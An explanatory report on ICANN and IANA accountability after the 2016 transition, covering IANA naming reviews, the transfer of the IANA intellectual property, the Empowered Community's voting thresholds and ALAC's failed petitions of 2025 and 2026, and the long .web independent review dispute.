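The team recommended publishing the amended contract because its members had struggled to find the amendments themselves. They had drawn up findings about the contract, then discovered that ICANN and PTI had already dealt with the issues in those amendments. If an official review team with access to staff had this trouble, an ordinary domain manager would have had little chance of knowing the current terms.

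The findings are good evidence that PTI does its routine work well. They provide much less evidence about whether the replacement procedure would work, because the team found nothing that might have triggered it.

ICANN adopted the new review interval in 2026. The team had found that the old timetable left too little time to see the effects of the first review before the second began. ICANN's general counsel, John Jeffrey, announced in *Notice of Board Approval of ICANN Fundamental Bylaws Amendments* (2026) that the Board had approved the amendment on 3 May, along with another that provides for alternate members on the Customer Standing Committee. Both amendments changed Fundamental Bylaws, which the Board cannot alter without the Empowered Community's consent. The Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) recorded that consent on 3 July.

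According to CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews*, the amendment does not change the purpose, scope, composition or powers of the reviews. It makes them less frequent. Under the old rule, the next review would have been due by the autumn of 2028. BTW Media dates the second review's final report to July 2025, so the new deadline would be July 2030.

The review team pointed out that, under the change, a stalled review would also delay the next one, because a late final report moves back the next deadline. The team therefore wanted the Board to put controls in place to keep reviews on schedule. During the public consultation, commenters asked for an earlier effectiveness review if performance showed signs of decline, according to a summary by ICANN (2026).

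### Who owns the IANA name

A new operator would also need the right to use the IANA name and the website iana.org, where engineers look up the registries. Before the transition, ICANN owned the trademarks, the logo and the domain names iana.org, iana.com and iana.net. If ICANN had been replaced but had kept these assets, it could have made its successor's job very difficult.

According to *IANA Intellectual Property* (Crépin-Leblond, 2026), the law firm Sidley Austin compared ICANN, PTI and an independent trust in 2015 as possible owners of IANA's intellectual property. It tested each option against events such as a change of operator and insolvency. A trust was the most complicated choice, but it would keep the assets out of an insolvent operator's estate and separate their owner from the operator, as the numbers community had already requested. ICANN's Board agreed to give up ownership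 but insisted on running iana.org for as long as ICANN or PTI remained the operator.

The assets went to the IETF Trust, which licensed them back to ICANN for PTI's use. Because the Trust was close to one of the three communities, the agreements also created a Community Coordination Group, with three representatives from each community. The Trust must consult this group, and needs its written approval before licensing a new operator. The group has a co-chair for each community, who can direct the Trust to end the licence for that community's service.

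The arrangement was weakest for names. The names community had no legal body that could sign, so ICANN signed on its behalf. ICANN now holds the licence and also formally represents one of the communities meant to supervise it. Sidley Austin identified this conflict at the time.

Crépin-Leblond's paper is a personal submission to the chair of ICANN's Board, dated 15 April 2026, and takes one side in a dispute over these agreements. In July 2024, the IETF Trust announced plans to transfer the assets to a new Delaware company, the IETF Intellectual Property Management Corporation. In February 2026, the parties received draft agreements to replace the Trust with the company.

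Crépin-Leblond objects that Sidley Austin assessed whether the Trust was a suitable owner, but nobody has done the same for the company. He also alleges that the assets appear to have moved already without the coordination group's authority, and that one person then signed a licence back to the Trust on behalf of both sides. By his account, the group never held its first meeting, where it was supposed to adopt its rules. He presents these points as concerns that need independent investigation, not as established legal findings.

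The draft agreements, as Crépin-Leblond describes them, present the change as a routine succession in which the company takes over all of the Trust's obligations. ICANN, the regional registries and the IETF's legal entity would sign the agreement that governs the coordination group. It also states that the Trust and the company consulted the communities through the group and received the group's consent. Crépin-Leblond replies that nothing in the documents shows when or how the group consented, or whether it approved the transfer of the assets as well as the change of party.

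Records of the group's decision could settle much of this disagreement. But if he is right that the group has no rules on voting or quorum, it may be hard to tell what would count as its consent. His allegations matter because the participants created the group to protect assets a successor would need, and it may not have been working as designed. None of the allegations concerns errors in the root zone.

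### The missing outside customer

BTW Media argues that the transition ended the US government's privileged position but also removed a useful combination of features. NTIA was independent of the operator, was the customer named in the contract, regularly decided whether to continue the contract, and could hold a competition for the work on its own authority. No institution now combines these features. ICANN is the named customer but controls the operator, PTI. The Customer Standing Committee is close to the users but cannot replace PTI. A separation working group can hold a competition only after several other bodies agree.

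The bylaws and the contract support this criticism as it applies to names, though the article gets two details slightly wrong. It refers to a ban on PTI subcontracting "the whole obligation", but the ban covers any part of the work. It also gives too much weight to the community's ability to make the Board reconsider a refusal. The Board can refuse again, which makes the criticism stronger.

The main reply is that a single party with the power to dismiss the operator could abuse it. A government might threaten to replace PTI to influence what goes into the root zone, and other countries had disliked NTIA's role largely because of this possibility. A company or a group of registries with the same power might use it to punish an unpopular decision. BTW Media accepts this and doesn't want to bring NTIA back. It regards the slow procedure as a necessary drawback of making capture harder.

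This reply is convincing for sudden and obvious failures. If PTI stopped processing valid requests, the country and generic domain registries would suffer, and their councils would have good reason to agree. A gradual decline would be harder to deal with. PTI might keep meeting its monthly targets while it lost experienced staff or became more dependent on ICANN's shared services. Each council could reasonably decide to wait, and nobody in particular would be responsible for the delay. The old contract's expiry date forced somebody to make a decision.

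The agreements for numbers also weaken the reply, because they show that an outside customer need not be a government. Five regional registries hold a contract with ICANN in their own names and could abuse it only by working together. The names community could in principle have formed a legal body to hold a similar contract. That body would have needed its own protection against capture by the largest registries, and participants would have had to set it up before the government's contract expired.

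BTW Media suggests more modest improvements within the present system. Reviews could examine how ready a successor would be to take over, and PTI could rehearse parts of a handover, such as transferring records. A public timeline of each serious problem would show who knew about it and when. Reviewers could also work out whether PTI or ICANN had caused a failure.

The separation procedure can remove PTI but not ICANN. Any successor would work as ICANN's contractor, and ICANN would pay the operating costs needed for the service. A problem caused by ICANN's budget decisions would therefore continue under the new operator.

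## The Empowered Community and its petitions of 2025 and 2026

ICANN controls PTI by being its only member, but ICANN's own bylaws don't allow it to have members. Its Board answers instead to the Empowered Community, a separate nonprofit association with a fixed list of powers. The association has approved several changes to ICANN's most protected bylaws, but as of July 2026 it had never overruled the Board. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), one of its five constituent bodies, tried to start a challenge in 2025 and another in 2026, but no other body joined either attempt.

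### The five Decisional Participants

ICANN calls the association's constituent bodies Decisional Participants:

- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) represents the people and networks that use internet numbers. It acts through the Number Resource Organization (NRO), in which the five regional registries work together.
- The ccNSO brings together the managers of country domains who have chosen to join it.
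- The GNSO develops policy for generic domains. Its Council has one house for the companies that run generic domains or sell names in them, and another for commercial and noncommercial users.
- ALAC represents individual internet users, whom it reaches through regional organisations.
- The GAC represents governments.

Each body has an equal say in a final decision, however many people it represents. BTW Media describes this as pluralism by type of institution, unrelated to population. Each body also writes its own rules on who may petition it and how it decides. An ordinary internet user can take a complaint to ALAC but may have no standing to petition the ccNSO, and nobody can petition the association directly.

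Five representatives, one for each body, form the Empowered Community Administration. They send notices, run public forums and count decisions. Each may act only on instructions from their body, so they cannot make deals among themselves. When ALAC's petitions failed, the Administration issued the notices that ended them. In 2025, ALAC's own representative was one of the five signatories.

### A designator instead of a member

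Full membership would have given the community the enforceable powers the accountability group wanted, since members of a California nonprofit have legal rights that do not depend on the board's goodwill. But ICANN would have had to decide who its members were, and its work affects everyone who uses the internet. Participants also worried about the legal duties that membership might bring.

California law offers a narrower role, the designator, who can choose and remove a nonprofit's directors but lacks a member's other rights. The group made the Empowered Community the "sole designator" of ICANN's directors, apart from the president, whose job comes with a Board seat. It then gave the Community other powers through the bylaws and barred the Board from amending those provisions alone.

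In practice, ICANN's Nominating Committee and several of the constituent bodies choose the directors, each filling particular seats, and the Administration formally designates the people they choose. Because a director sits on the Board by the association's designation, a valid removal notice from the association ends the director's term.

The association cannot own property, hire staff, write domain policy or propose a bylaw amendment. Anything it does outside its listed powers has no legal effect. Within those powers, it can go to court, and ICANN has agreed not to argue that it lacks standing to sue. BTW Media compares this arrangement to a circuit breaker, which seems fair because the association can stop certain things from happening but cannot run ICANN or tell the Board what to do next.

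### Powers and thresholds

Powers that could cause more disruption have higher thresholds. In most cases, a minimum number of bodies must support using the power, and no more than one may object.

| Power | Needed to start | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reject an ICANN or IANA budget, an operating or strategic plan, or listed decisions about PTI | Two bodies | Four support, at most one objects |
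| Reject a standard bylaw amendment | Two bodies | Three support, at most one objects |
| Approve a change to a Fundamental Bylaw or the articles of incorporation | A Board proposal | Three support, at most one objects |
| Approve a sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | A Board proposal | Four support, at most one objects |
| Remove a director chosen by the Nominating Committee | Two bodies | Three support, at most one objects |
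| Remove a director chosen by one of the constituent bodies | That body | Three-quarters of that body |
| Recall the whole Board except the president | Three bodies | Four support, at most one objects |
| Request reconsideration or an Independent Review Process | Two bodies | Three support, at most one objects |

If a standard bylaw amendment results from a formal policy process, the body that ran the process may have to be one of the three supporters of a rejection. The bylaws also provide rights to inspect ICANN's records. Any three bodies together can require an independent investigation of a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement.

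The GAC, which represents governments, has no vote when the community challenges a Board action that carries out the GAC's consensus advice, if that advice was a material factor in the action. It keeps its vote on everything else. This exception prevents governments from supplying the reason for a decision and then helping to protect it. Such a challenge needs only three supporters, because requiring four would give each of the four remaining bodies a veto.

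### How a rejection works

A standard bylaw amendment, a budget or a plan takes effect unless the community rejects it. The procedure has four stages:

1. ICANN's Secretary notifies the five bodies of the Board's decision. For 21 days, an individual may petition any of them to reject it. A body that accepts a petition must publish its reasons. For budgets and plans, somebody must generally have raised the issue during the public consultation.
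2. The petitioning body looks for a second supporter. It has until seven days after the petition period ends. If nobody joins by then, the process stops automatically.
3. If a second body joins, ICANN holds a community forum, where the Board, the staff and anyone else interested can discuss the objection. The forum makes no decision.
4. The five bodies then have 21 days to support the rejection, object to it or abstain. Silence counts as abstention. If enough of them support it, the Board's decision is void.

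The seven days run from the end of the petition period, so the other bodies have a week to consider a petition made on the last day and longer to consider one made earlier.

Most rejection periods are uneventful. In May 2026, four opened together, for two annual budgets, a five-year plan and the bylaw amendment that ALAC opposed. *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* (2026), a collection of emails by Christian Wheeler of ICANN's staff, records that nobody petitioned against the budgets or the plan, so those three processes ended on the first deadline.

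### The odds of reaching a threshold

A toy calculation gives a feel for the thresholds. Suppose that each of the five bodies decides independently, supporting a measure with probability 0.5, objecting with probability 0.25 and abstaining with probability 0.25. The probability of getting exactly *s* supporters, *o* objectors and *a* abstainers is

5! / (*s*! *o*! *a*!) × 0.5^*s* × 0.25^*o* × 0.25^*a*

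Five outcomes have at least three supporters and no more than one objector:

| Support | Object | Abstain | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1% |

They add up to 42 per cent. If the measure needs four supporters, only the last three rows count, and the chance falls to 19 per cent. Requiring one more supporter therefore cuts it by more than half, even though each body is twice as likely to support the measure as to oppose it. By the same method, under the GAC rule, which excludes the GAC and lowers the threshold to three, the other four bodies would reach the threshold 31 per cent of the time. If it stayed at four, they would reach it 6 per cent of the time.

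The assumption of independence is unrealistic. The five bodies read the same documents, attend the same meetings and draw on the same limited supply of volunteers. The Board consults them before it acts, so many of its proposals have already lost their most controversial parts. One body's refusal can also persuade another that a petition isn't worth the effort. If all five always decided alike, a measure would pass half the time whether it needed three supporters or four.

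ALAC's experience fits the model badly. A petitioner needs only one of the other four bodies to join. If each joined independently with probability 0.5, all four would refuse one time in sixteen, and two petitions in a row would fail this way once in 256 attempts. Two cases are too few to establish the true probabilities, but neither petition reached the final threshold of three or four supporters, so that threshold did not stop them.

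### Approving a Fundamental Bylaw

The Board must get the Empowered Community's consent to change a Fundamental Bylaw. ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025) lists the subjects these bylaws protect, including ICANN's mission, how it selects directors, its accountability mechanisms, its duty to support the IANA functions and the rules for amending the bylaws.

The Board's proposal starts the process, so nobody has to petition or find a second supporter. For amendments proposed in November 2024, ICANN had to hold a forum within 30 days or at its next public meeting, and a 21-day decision period followed (NRO, 2024).

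Approving a fundamental amendment takes at least three supporters and no more than one objector, the same threshold as rejecting a standard amendment. Abstaining therefore helps a standard amendment but hinders a fundamental one, which fails if all five bodies stay silent, whereas a standard amendment takes effect. In the toy model, the Board would lose 42 per cent of votes on standard amendments and 58 per cent of votes on fundamental ones.

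The Board has nonetheless won approval easily. In 2023, the community approved changes to the reviews of IANA naming and to the process for replacing the operator. In January 2025, the Empowered Community Administration certified its approval of the November 2024 amendments, which changed the rules on reconsideration and independent review. Four bodies supported the two amendments of July 2026, including the one that made IANA reviews less frequent, while the GAC abstained. According to CADE, the ASO agreed to them after finding that they had no operational effect on the number registries.

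### The 2025 petition

ALAC's dispute with the Board concerned a different set of reviews, the Accountability and Transparency Reviews. In each one, a team from the community examines how well ICANN answers to the public and recommends improvements. These reviews began under the Affirmation of Commitments, ICANN's 2009 agreement with NTIA. The designers of the transition moved them into the bylaws, which require one every five years.

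The third review started at the end of 2018 and finished in 2020. Kevin Murphy, who reports on the domain industry, explained in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (2025) that ICANN had still not carried out all of that review's recommendations. The Board had already put off the fourth review by a year. In May 2025 it deferred the review again without setting a new date, and asked ICANN's chief executive to start redesigning the whole review programme. Supporters of this "review of reviews" argued that volunteers were spending too much time examining ICANN and too little getting anything done.

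On 19 June 2025, ALAC asked the other bodies to join a request for reconsideration, in which the community asks ICANN to look at a decision again. ASO's *Community Reconsideration Petition from ALAC to the Empowered Community Administration* (2025) lists the decisions ALAC challenged: the deferral, the instruction to design a new programme, and the plan for community discussions as far as it affected the fourth review. Murphy reported that no Decisional Participant had tried this since the transition. He thought the GAC was ALAC's most natural ally and the GNSO was the most likely to object.

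The other bodies had 21 days to respond. The ccNSO asked managers of country domains for their views between 25 June and 1 July. The draft decision for its Council (ccNSO, 2025) records one comment, from someone who wanted to know the cost of the fourth review compared with "doing a whole load of nothing". The Council decided against the petition. Because the deadline was short, it treated the decision as administrative, so the ccNSO's members could not call a vote on it.

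Alejandra Reynoso, who chaired the Council, gave its reasons in a letter to ALAC's chair, Jonathan Zuck, on 9 July (*Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request*, 2025). She wrote that ICANN took so long to carry out one review's recommendations that the next review, already late, began before the work was finished. She thought another review would repeat the problem, and she wanted the community first to reconsider the purpose, number and frequency of all the reviews. She agreed with ALAC that the system was failing but disagreed about what to do.

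No other body supported the petition either, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025) ended the process on 11 July without a forum or a vote.

A year later, ALAC wrote that the other bodies had "summarily dismissed" its petition "without explanation". Reynoso's letter shows that this was untrue of the ccNSO, which had explained its decision although the bylaws did not require it to. ALAC's own correspondence also contradicts the claim. In *Follow up to ALAC Empowered Community appeal* (August 2025), a letter to ICANN's leaders, Zuck thanked representatives of the other bodies for discussing the petition. He reported that several of them thought disregard for the bylaws was a problem but doubted that a fourth review would solve it. ALAC might fairly have complained of a weakness in the rules, which allow a body to let a petition lapse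 without giving reasons.

### The 2026 petition

On 3 May 2026, the Board approved a standard bylaw amendment, Article 27.6, to pause the reviews formally for twelve months. ICANN could extend the pause once, to 24 months at most, if its constituent bodies agreed or if recommendations for a new system of reviews were moving forward. After that, the old reviews would have to restart in sequence unless something had replaced them.

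ALAC set out its objections in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026). The most striking was a projected nine-year gap between accountability reviews. The third review reported in May 2020, and ALAC estimated that the fourth would finish in September 2029, allowing 24 months for the pause, 90 days for a grace period and about a year for the review itself. It also expected a gap of at least nine years between reviews of ICANN's security, and well over a decade between reviews of the directory of domain owners.

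ALAC's earliest date for new recommendations, September 2029, assumed the longest pause that the amendment allowed. With a twelve-month pause and the same other assumptions, the date would be about September 2028. The gap would still be more than eight years, although the bylaw calls for a review every five years. ALAC's other prediction was harder to dispute, because nothing guaranteed that the community would agree on a new system, that the Board would adopt it, or that ICANN would implement it on time.

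ALAC also objected to the Board changing a rule after failing to follow it. It argued that ICANN had not carried out recommendations from a 2018 review of competition and consumer choice, and that a further delay would leave nobody to examine this failure. It accused ICANN of giving priority to a new round of top-level domains, which would bring in money. During the public consultation that spring, ALAC had asked for stronger safeguards against long delays, and it said the Board had adopted few if any of them. It conceded that it had submitted the requests as comments rather than formal advice.

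Zuck argued in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (2026), his invitation to the other bodies, that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". He reasoned that an open breach at least leaves the original promise in place, while an amendment makes the delay the rule.

The GNSO's intellectual property group reached the opposite conclusion, and Chew (2026) relayed its reasoning to her ALAC colleagues in *GNSO Council has not supported the ALAC Rejection Action Petition*. Most of the group's members who gave a view shared ALAC's concerns, including the one about unfinished recommendations. But they considered the existing situation an "open‑ended Bylaws breach" and preferred a pause with an end date and a compulsory restart. They also feared that rejecting the amendment would further delay the reviews and distract from the work on replacing them.

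ALAC's position had a practical weakness, because rejection would have voided the amendment but would not have convened a review team. The Board had already deferred the fourth review twice while the original bylaw was in force. To compel the Board to act, the community would have needed another remedy, such as independent review, with a separate petition and a new search for supporters.

The GNSO Council met on 7 June. Its minutes record that internet providers had worried about the deferral before, but thought a challenge now could undermine a half-finished redesign (GNSO Council, 2026). The domain registries broadly supported the amendment. The noncommercial group agreed with some of ALAC's points but not with the petition. The registrars, who sell domain names, had not had time to agree on an official position. All 20 votes went against joining the petition, according to the GNSO Council's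 *Motion to Accept/Reject a Rejection Action Petition Initiated by At-Large Advisory Council* (2026).

The ccNSO Council refused the same day. *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Reynoso, 2026) mentions comments from country domain managers and a Council discussion, but does not explain the decision. The ASO's answer depended on the regional registries' communities. The NRO asked for views on the registries' mailing lists and received none in favour of the petition (*Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community*, 2026). *ASO Announcement on ALAC rejection petition* (Valdez, 2026) gives this as the ASO's reason for declining. Silence on a mailing list is weak evidence of what network operators thought about the amendment, but the ASO had no mandate to support the petition without their support.

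The GAC gave no support either. The deadline passed at the end of 8 June, California time, so the amendment stood. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) certified the result.

The timetable may have lost ALAC some sympathy. ICANN's staff first announced 31 May as the last day for petitions, then corrected it to 1 June, and ALAC delivered its petition on the corrected date. Susan Payne, who chaired the GNSO Council, remarked that this left the Council only seven days to respond and suggested discussing the problem at ICANN's next meeting. An earlier petition would have given the registrars time to agree a position, but it probably would not have changed the result, since nobody on the Council voted in favour.

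### Rosenzweig's three explanations

In *The IANA Transition at Five*, written before either petition, Rosenzweig (2021) judged the Empowered Community too weak. Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former US homeland security official, had asked the Senate in 2016 for a trial period before the transfer became final. He disclosed that his consulting firm had clients with an interest in the DNS. He wrote that one of his fears from 2016, that foreign governments would gain too much influence, had not come true. But he thought ICANN had become less and less constrained by the people it was supposed to answer to, and he gave three reasons.

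The association needed agreement among groups as varied as businesses, governments, engineers and ordinary users, and he considered this about as likely as consensus at the United Nations. Its rules also made inaction the default, so anyone who benefited from inaction had a reason to withhold agreement. Its part-time volunteers relied on ICANN's staff for administration and expertise, even though they were meant to scrutinise that staff's work.

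The best-known reply came in 2022 from Drazek, Carter and colleagues, seven participants in the transition who included Milton Mueller. They had a stake in the answer because they had helped to negotiate the reforms, and Keith Drazek worked for Verisign, which gained from one of the decisions that Rosenzweig criticised. They argued that the association was a last resort against a Board that had lost the confidence of most of the community, and that its existence could discourage the Board from going too far even if no one used it.

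An action needs the support of three or four of the five bodies, depending on the power, and no more than one may object. Rosenzweig therefore overstated the rule when he wrote that all the stakeholders had to approve. Drazek and colleagues corrected this, although their figure of 60 per cent leaves out the limit on objections and the powers that need four supporters. ALAC's petitions support a narrower version of Rosenzweig's point. Several groups agreed with ALAC about the problem but would not agree to its remedy, and under the rules they could not support one without the other.

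The evidence for obstruction is weak. A registry might prefer a weaker system of reviews and could help bring it about by doing nothing. But noncommercial groups, which had no obvious financial reason to protect the Board, also voted against the 2026 petition. The bodies cited workload, timing and the order in which to do things. They may have had other motives, but nothing in the published correspondence suggests it.

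The petitions depended on ICANN's staff, but this made little visible difference to them. In 2026, staff calculated the deadlines, sent the reminders and drafted the notice that ended ALAC's challenge, which they planned to send on the Administration's behalf unless somebody objected. This was clerical work, and their one correction gave ALAC an extra day. Dependence on staff matters more in accountability reviews, which let volunteers investigate ICANN with a mandate of their own. In 2025, the Board postponed one of these reviews and asked its chief executive to lead the redesign.

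Rosenzweig's examples also point to a cause that he did not list, the Empowered Community's limited powers. In early 2020, ICANN consulted the public on letting Verisign raise the price of .com names by 7 per cent a year in four of the next six years. It received more than 9,000 comments, over 98 per cent of them opposed. ICANN's staff summarised them on 26 March, and the next day the chief executive announced that he would sign the agreement. Rosenzweig asked why the Empowered Community had done nothing, but it has no power to reject a registry contract. It could have asked for reconsideration, or for independent review if the agreement broke ICANN's own rules. In this case, its limited powers were at least as much of an obstacle as the need for consensus.

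### Deterrence and capture

Drazek and colleagues noted in 2022 that no constituent body had yet petitioned to use the community's powers. They inferred that none of these bodies believed the Board had violated its mission or bylaws. They also thought the possibility of a challenge had influenced the Board's 2020 decision to block the sale of .org, though Rosenzweig credited that decision to California's attorney general.

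Deterrence is hard to test because, when it works, nothing happens. Rosenzweig acknowledged that years without a challenge might partly reflect satisfaction with ICANN, and that using the strongest powers would be a sign of failure, like impeaching a president. But the absence of challenges could also mean that bringing one was too much trouble. BTW Media proposes looking for better evidence, such as changes the Board made to a proposal after one of the bodies threatened to petition.

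The dispute over the reviews is better evidence than the silence, and it counts against the inference that Drazek and colleagues drew. In 2026, the intellectual property group called the delay a breach of the bylaws but still voted to leave the Board's decision alone. A quiet year therefore doesn't show that everyone thinks the Board is following its rules. The Board has also seen that it can miss a bylaws deadline by years without a second body formally objecting. It might still expect the five bodies to unite against something more serious, such as trying to abolish the reviews.

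The stronger defence of the rule is that requiring a second supporter guards against capture. ICANN's bylaws commit it to balancing different interests "while also avoiding capture". ALAC wrote its 2025 petition as a statement of what "the EC, and by extension the ICANN community, believes", although four of the five bodies had not endorsed it. Without the rule, ALAC could have taken that claim into a formal process on its own, and an industry group that had won control of one body could have done the same.

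The successful approvals show that the association can consult, decide and answer on time. The ASO, the ccNSO and the GNSO all declined to join ALAC in June 2026, and all approved two Fundamental Bylaw amendments by early July. But the Board had proposed those amendments after public consultation and nobody was fighting them, so the approvals are little evidence of whether the same bodies would combine against the Board. They do confirm that the Board needs the association's consent, since the amendments would have failed without it.

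The defenders' argument also depends on ICANN's regular reviews taking place. Drazek and colleagues advised people with concerns about ICANN's performance to raise them through those reviews, and to keep the community's powers for extreme cases. With the accountability review on hold, ALAC had to choose between ordinary comments, which the Board could decline to adopt, and a constitutional challenge that its peers thought excessive.

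BTW Media suggests adding intermediate steps between the two. A single body might have the right to a reasoned response from the Board by a fixed date, or to a public meeting on a specific complaint. Each body could also be required to explain in writing why it declined to support a petition. At present, a petitioner must win a second supporter before ICANN will hold a forum, so the bodies have to take sides before hearing the arguments together. Holding the discussion first would preserve the final thresholds and the protection they give against capture.

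## The .web dispute and independent review of ICANN's decisions

A company that ICANN has harmed can take it to arbitration under the Independent Review Process (IRP) without the support of any of the five bodies. The longest test of this process concerned .web, a top-level domain that seven applicants wanted. Verisign had secretly funded the winning bid in the auction for the domain, which led to complaints. In 2021, Afilias, a losing bidder, won a ruling that ICANN had mishandled those complaints, but the domain still went to Verisign five years later.

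### Who may file and what a panel may decide

A claimant must have been "materially and adversely affected" by something ICANN did or failed to do, as ICANN (2023) put it in a filing in the .web case. Disagreeing with a policy is not enough. A claim may concern the conduct of ICANN's staff as well as its Board, according to ICANN's *Establishment of Standing Panel for Independent Review Process*.

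Most claimants first ask for "cooperative engagement", a form of mediation during which ICANN puts the disputed action on hold. If mediation fails, three arbitrators hear the case under the rules of the International Centre for Dispute Resolution. Domain Incite, Kevin Murphy's news site, reports that reviews typically take years and cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars in panel fees. ICANNWiki says that each side pays its own lawyers, although a panel can make the loser cover the winner's administrative costs. ICANN pays for everything only when the Empowered Community is the claimant.

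ICANN's bylaws allow a panel, at the end of a review, to declare that ICANN broke its rules, recommend that ICANN suspend an action until the Board has considered the ruling, and divide the costs. The listed powers do not include reversing a decision, awarding damages or choosing who runs a domain.

### What the 2016 reforms changed

Independent review existed before the transition, but it was much weaker. Panels could examine only the Board's conduct, asking whether directors had a conflict of interest, had enough facts and had used independent judgment. ICANN also maintained that the rulings were advisory.

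The reforms extended review to the staff's conduct and changed the standard of review. A panel now makes an "objective, de novo examination", which means that it judges the facts for itself without deferring to ICANN's view of them. It must still respect the Board's reasonable business judgment when a claim concerns the directors' fiduciary duties. Rulings are now final and binding as far as the law allows, and a claimant can ask a court to enforce a ruling that the Board rejects.

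A review panel's ruling binds ICANN only on matters the panel had the power to decide, so making rulings binding adds less than it seems to. If a panel declares that ICANN broke its bylaws, ICANN can no longer deny it, but the declaration does not settle what the Board must do next.

The reforms also called for a Standing Panel, a permanent pool of arbitrators who would know ICANN's work and rule more consistently. The bylaw requires at least seven members with legal expertise and knowledge of the DNS (quoted in ICANN, 2020). The Board approved a list of candidates in January 2024, as Murphy reported in *ICANN picks its first ever Supreme Court* (2024), and ICANN (2024) named the first twelve members on 23 September, almost eight years after the transition. In *ICANN names its Supreme Court judges* (2024), Murphy noted that one member was African and the others were North American or European.

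The delay affected appeals as well as the choice of arbitrators. The bylaws assign appeals to the full Standing Panel, so for those eight years parties could not appeal a panel's decision.

### How Verisign won the .web auction

ICANN accepted applications for new top-level domains in 2012. The seven applicants for .web included Afilias, Google, Nu Dot Co (NDC), and the registry company Donuts. Verisign did not apply. According to Domain Name Wire (2026), Verisign decided it wanted .web only after the application period had closed, and then made a private deal with NDC. Under this Domain Acquisition Agreement, Verisign would fund NDC's bid, and NDC would transfer the right to operate .web to Verisign if it won.

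The backer's identity mattered because, as Rosenzweig explains, people in 2016 thought .web might be the only viable competitor to Verisign's .com and .net.

The applicants could have settled the matter in a private auction, where the losers share the winner's payment. One applicant promised NDC at least $17 million if NDC lost. NDC refused and insisted on ICANN's "auction of last resort", in which the losers receive nothing. NDC won in July 2016 at a price of $135 million, the amount bid by Afilias, the second-highest bidder. The losers had a grievance about the rules and another about the tens of millions of dollars that each had expected to receive. Donuts sued, but a judge dismissed the case.

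### ICANN's failure to decide

The losing bidders argued that the deal, and NDC's silence about it, had broken ICANN's published rules for applications and auctions. For years, ICANN neither accepted nor rejected this argument.

ICANN's staff learned of the agreement shortly after the auction and did not tell the other bidders. In November 2016 the Board discussed the complaints and chose not to rule on them. ICANN referred the deal to the US Department of Justice because of Verisign's market power, and the department cleared it in 2018. The department was reviewing the deal under competition law, so it was still ICANN's responsibility to decide whether NDC had followed the auction rules.

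In June 2018, ICANN's staff began the steps that would have given NDC the contract for .web. The Board knew this and again did not act on the complaints. ICANN was close to handing over the domain, although no one had decided whether the winning bid was valid. Afilias filed for independent review that year.

### The ruling of May 2021

The arbitration took three years and included a week-long online hearing. Dechert, the law firm that represented Afilias, describes extensive cross-examination of witnesses from ICANN, Verisign and NDC. ICANN (2021) dates the ruling to 20 May 2021.

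According to ICANN's own record, the panel declared Afilias the prevailing party and found that ICANN had violated its articles and bylaws. Dechert lists several breaches: ICANN had failed to decide whether the Domain Acquisition Agreement complied with the rules, the Board had failed to stop the staff from moving ahead in June 2018, and nobody had told Afilias about the Board's November 2016 meeting. The panel observed that ICANN had not addressed the complaints, even though it called them "legitimate, serious, and deserving of its careful attention". It added that ICANN had taken contradictory positions, including in the arbitration, that "at least in appearance undermine the impartiality of its processes".

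Afilias had asked the panel to cancel NDC's winning bid and award .web to Afilias as the runner-up. The panel declined and sent the matter back to ICANN. It recommended that ICANN take no further steps towards delegating .web until the Board had decided whether the agreement broke the rules and, if it did, whether to reject NDC's application and disqualify its bids.

The costs were complicated enough that reports of them seem to disagree. According to Domain Incite, the arbitration cost $1,198,493, and ICANN had to bear all of it, including by refunding $479,458 that Afilias had already paid. ICANN also owed Afilias $450,000 for legal fees from an earlier emergency application. The ruling cost ICANN about $1.65 million in total, not counting its own lawyers. Of this, $929,458 went to Afilias, which was less than 1 per cent of the auction price.

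Both sides claimed to have won, each describing a different part of the ruling. Dechert called it a victory. Domain Incite's *.web ruling hands Afilias a chance, Verisign a problem* reported that ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, emphasised that the panel had left the choice of operator to the Board.

### The Board's decision and the second review

Afilias asked the panel to interpret and correct its ruling. The panel issued a corrected version in July 2021 but rejected Afilias's further challenge on 21 December. According to ICANN, the panel called the request "frivolous" and ordered Afilias to pay costs.

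Meanwhile, NDC had alleged in a July 2021 letter to ICANN that Afilias contacted rival bidders during a blackout period before the auction, when the rules forbade such communication. A CircleID article (2021) that sided with Verisign argued that this misconduct should disqualify Afilias, and that ICANN had to examine the claims against every bidder before any arbitrator did.

The Board formally acknowledged the ruling in January 2022. On 30 April 2023, sixteen months after the ruling became final and almost seven years after the auction, it made the decision the panel had asked for, concluding that NDC had broken no rules and allowing contract talks to resume. Domain Incite found the Board's reasons hard to make out. Altanovo, the company that by then owned the Afilias application, later cited an "unredacted" copy of the resolution in its filings, which suggests that the public version was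 incomplete.

Altanovo consisted of the parts of Afilias that Donuts, now called Identity Digital, did not buy. It asked for cooperative engagement on the day ICANN announced the decision, and its request put .web on hold again. Verisign objected that "no one could conclude in good faith" that a second panel would rule for Altanovo, and accused Altanovo of seeking only delay. Verisign also quoted the Board's finding that the dispute had already cost each party "millions of dollars in legal fees".

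Altanovo filed for a second review on 14 July 2023, alleging among other things that ICANN had failed to treat it equally (Altanovo, 2023). A brief by Altanovo (2025) shows that in February 2025, nineteen months later, the parties were still arguing about what part NDC and Verisign could play in the case.

There was no second ruling. On 22 July 2026, Verisign (2026) announced that .web had entered the root zone with Verisign as its operator, after the "successful resolution of all previous disputes" on confidential terms. Murphy, in *.web could be a huge payday for Verisign* (2026), and Domain Name Wire both inferred that Verisign had paid Altanovo to drop its case, but neither cited the terms. On 24 July, ICANN's published records did not yet show a withdrawal, but a September article, CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, states that Altanovo withdrew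 that month.

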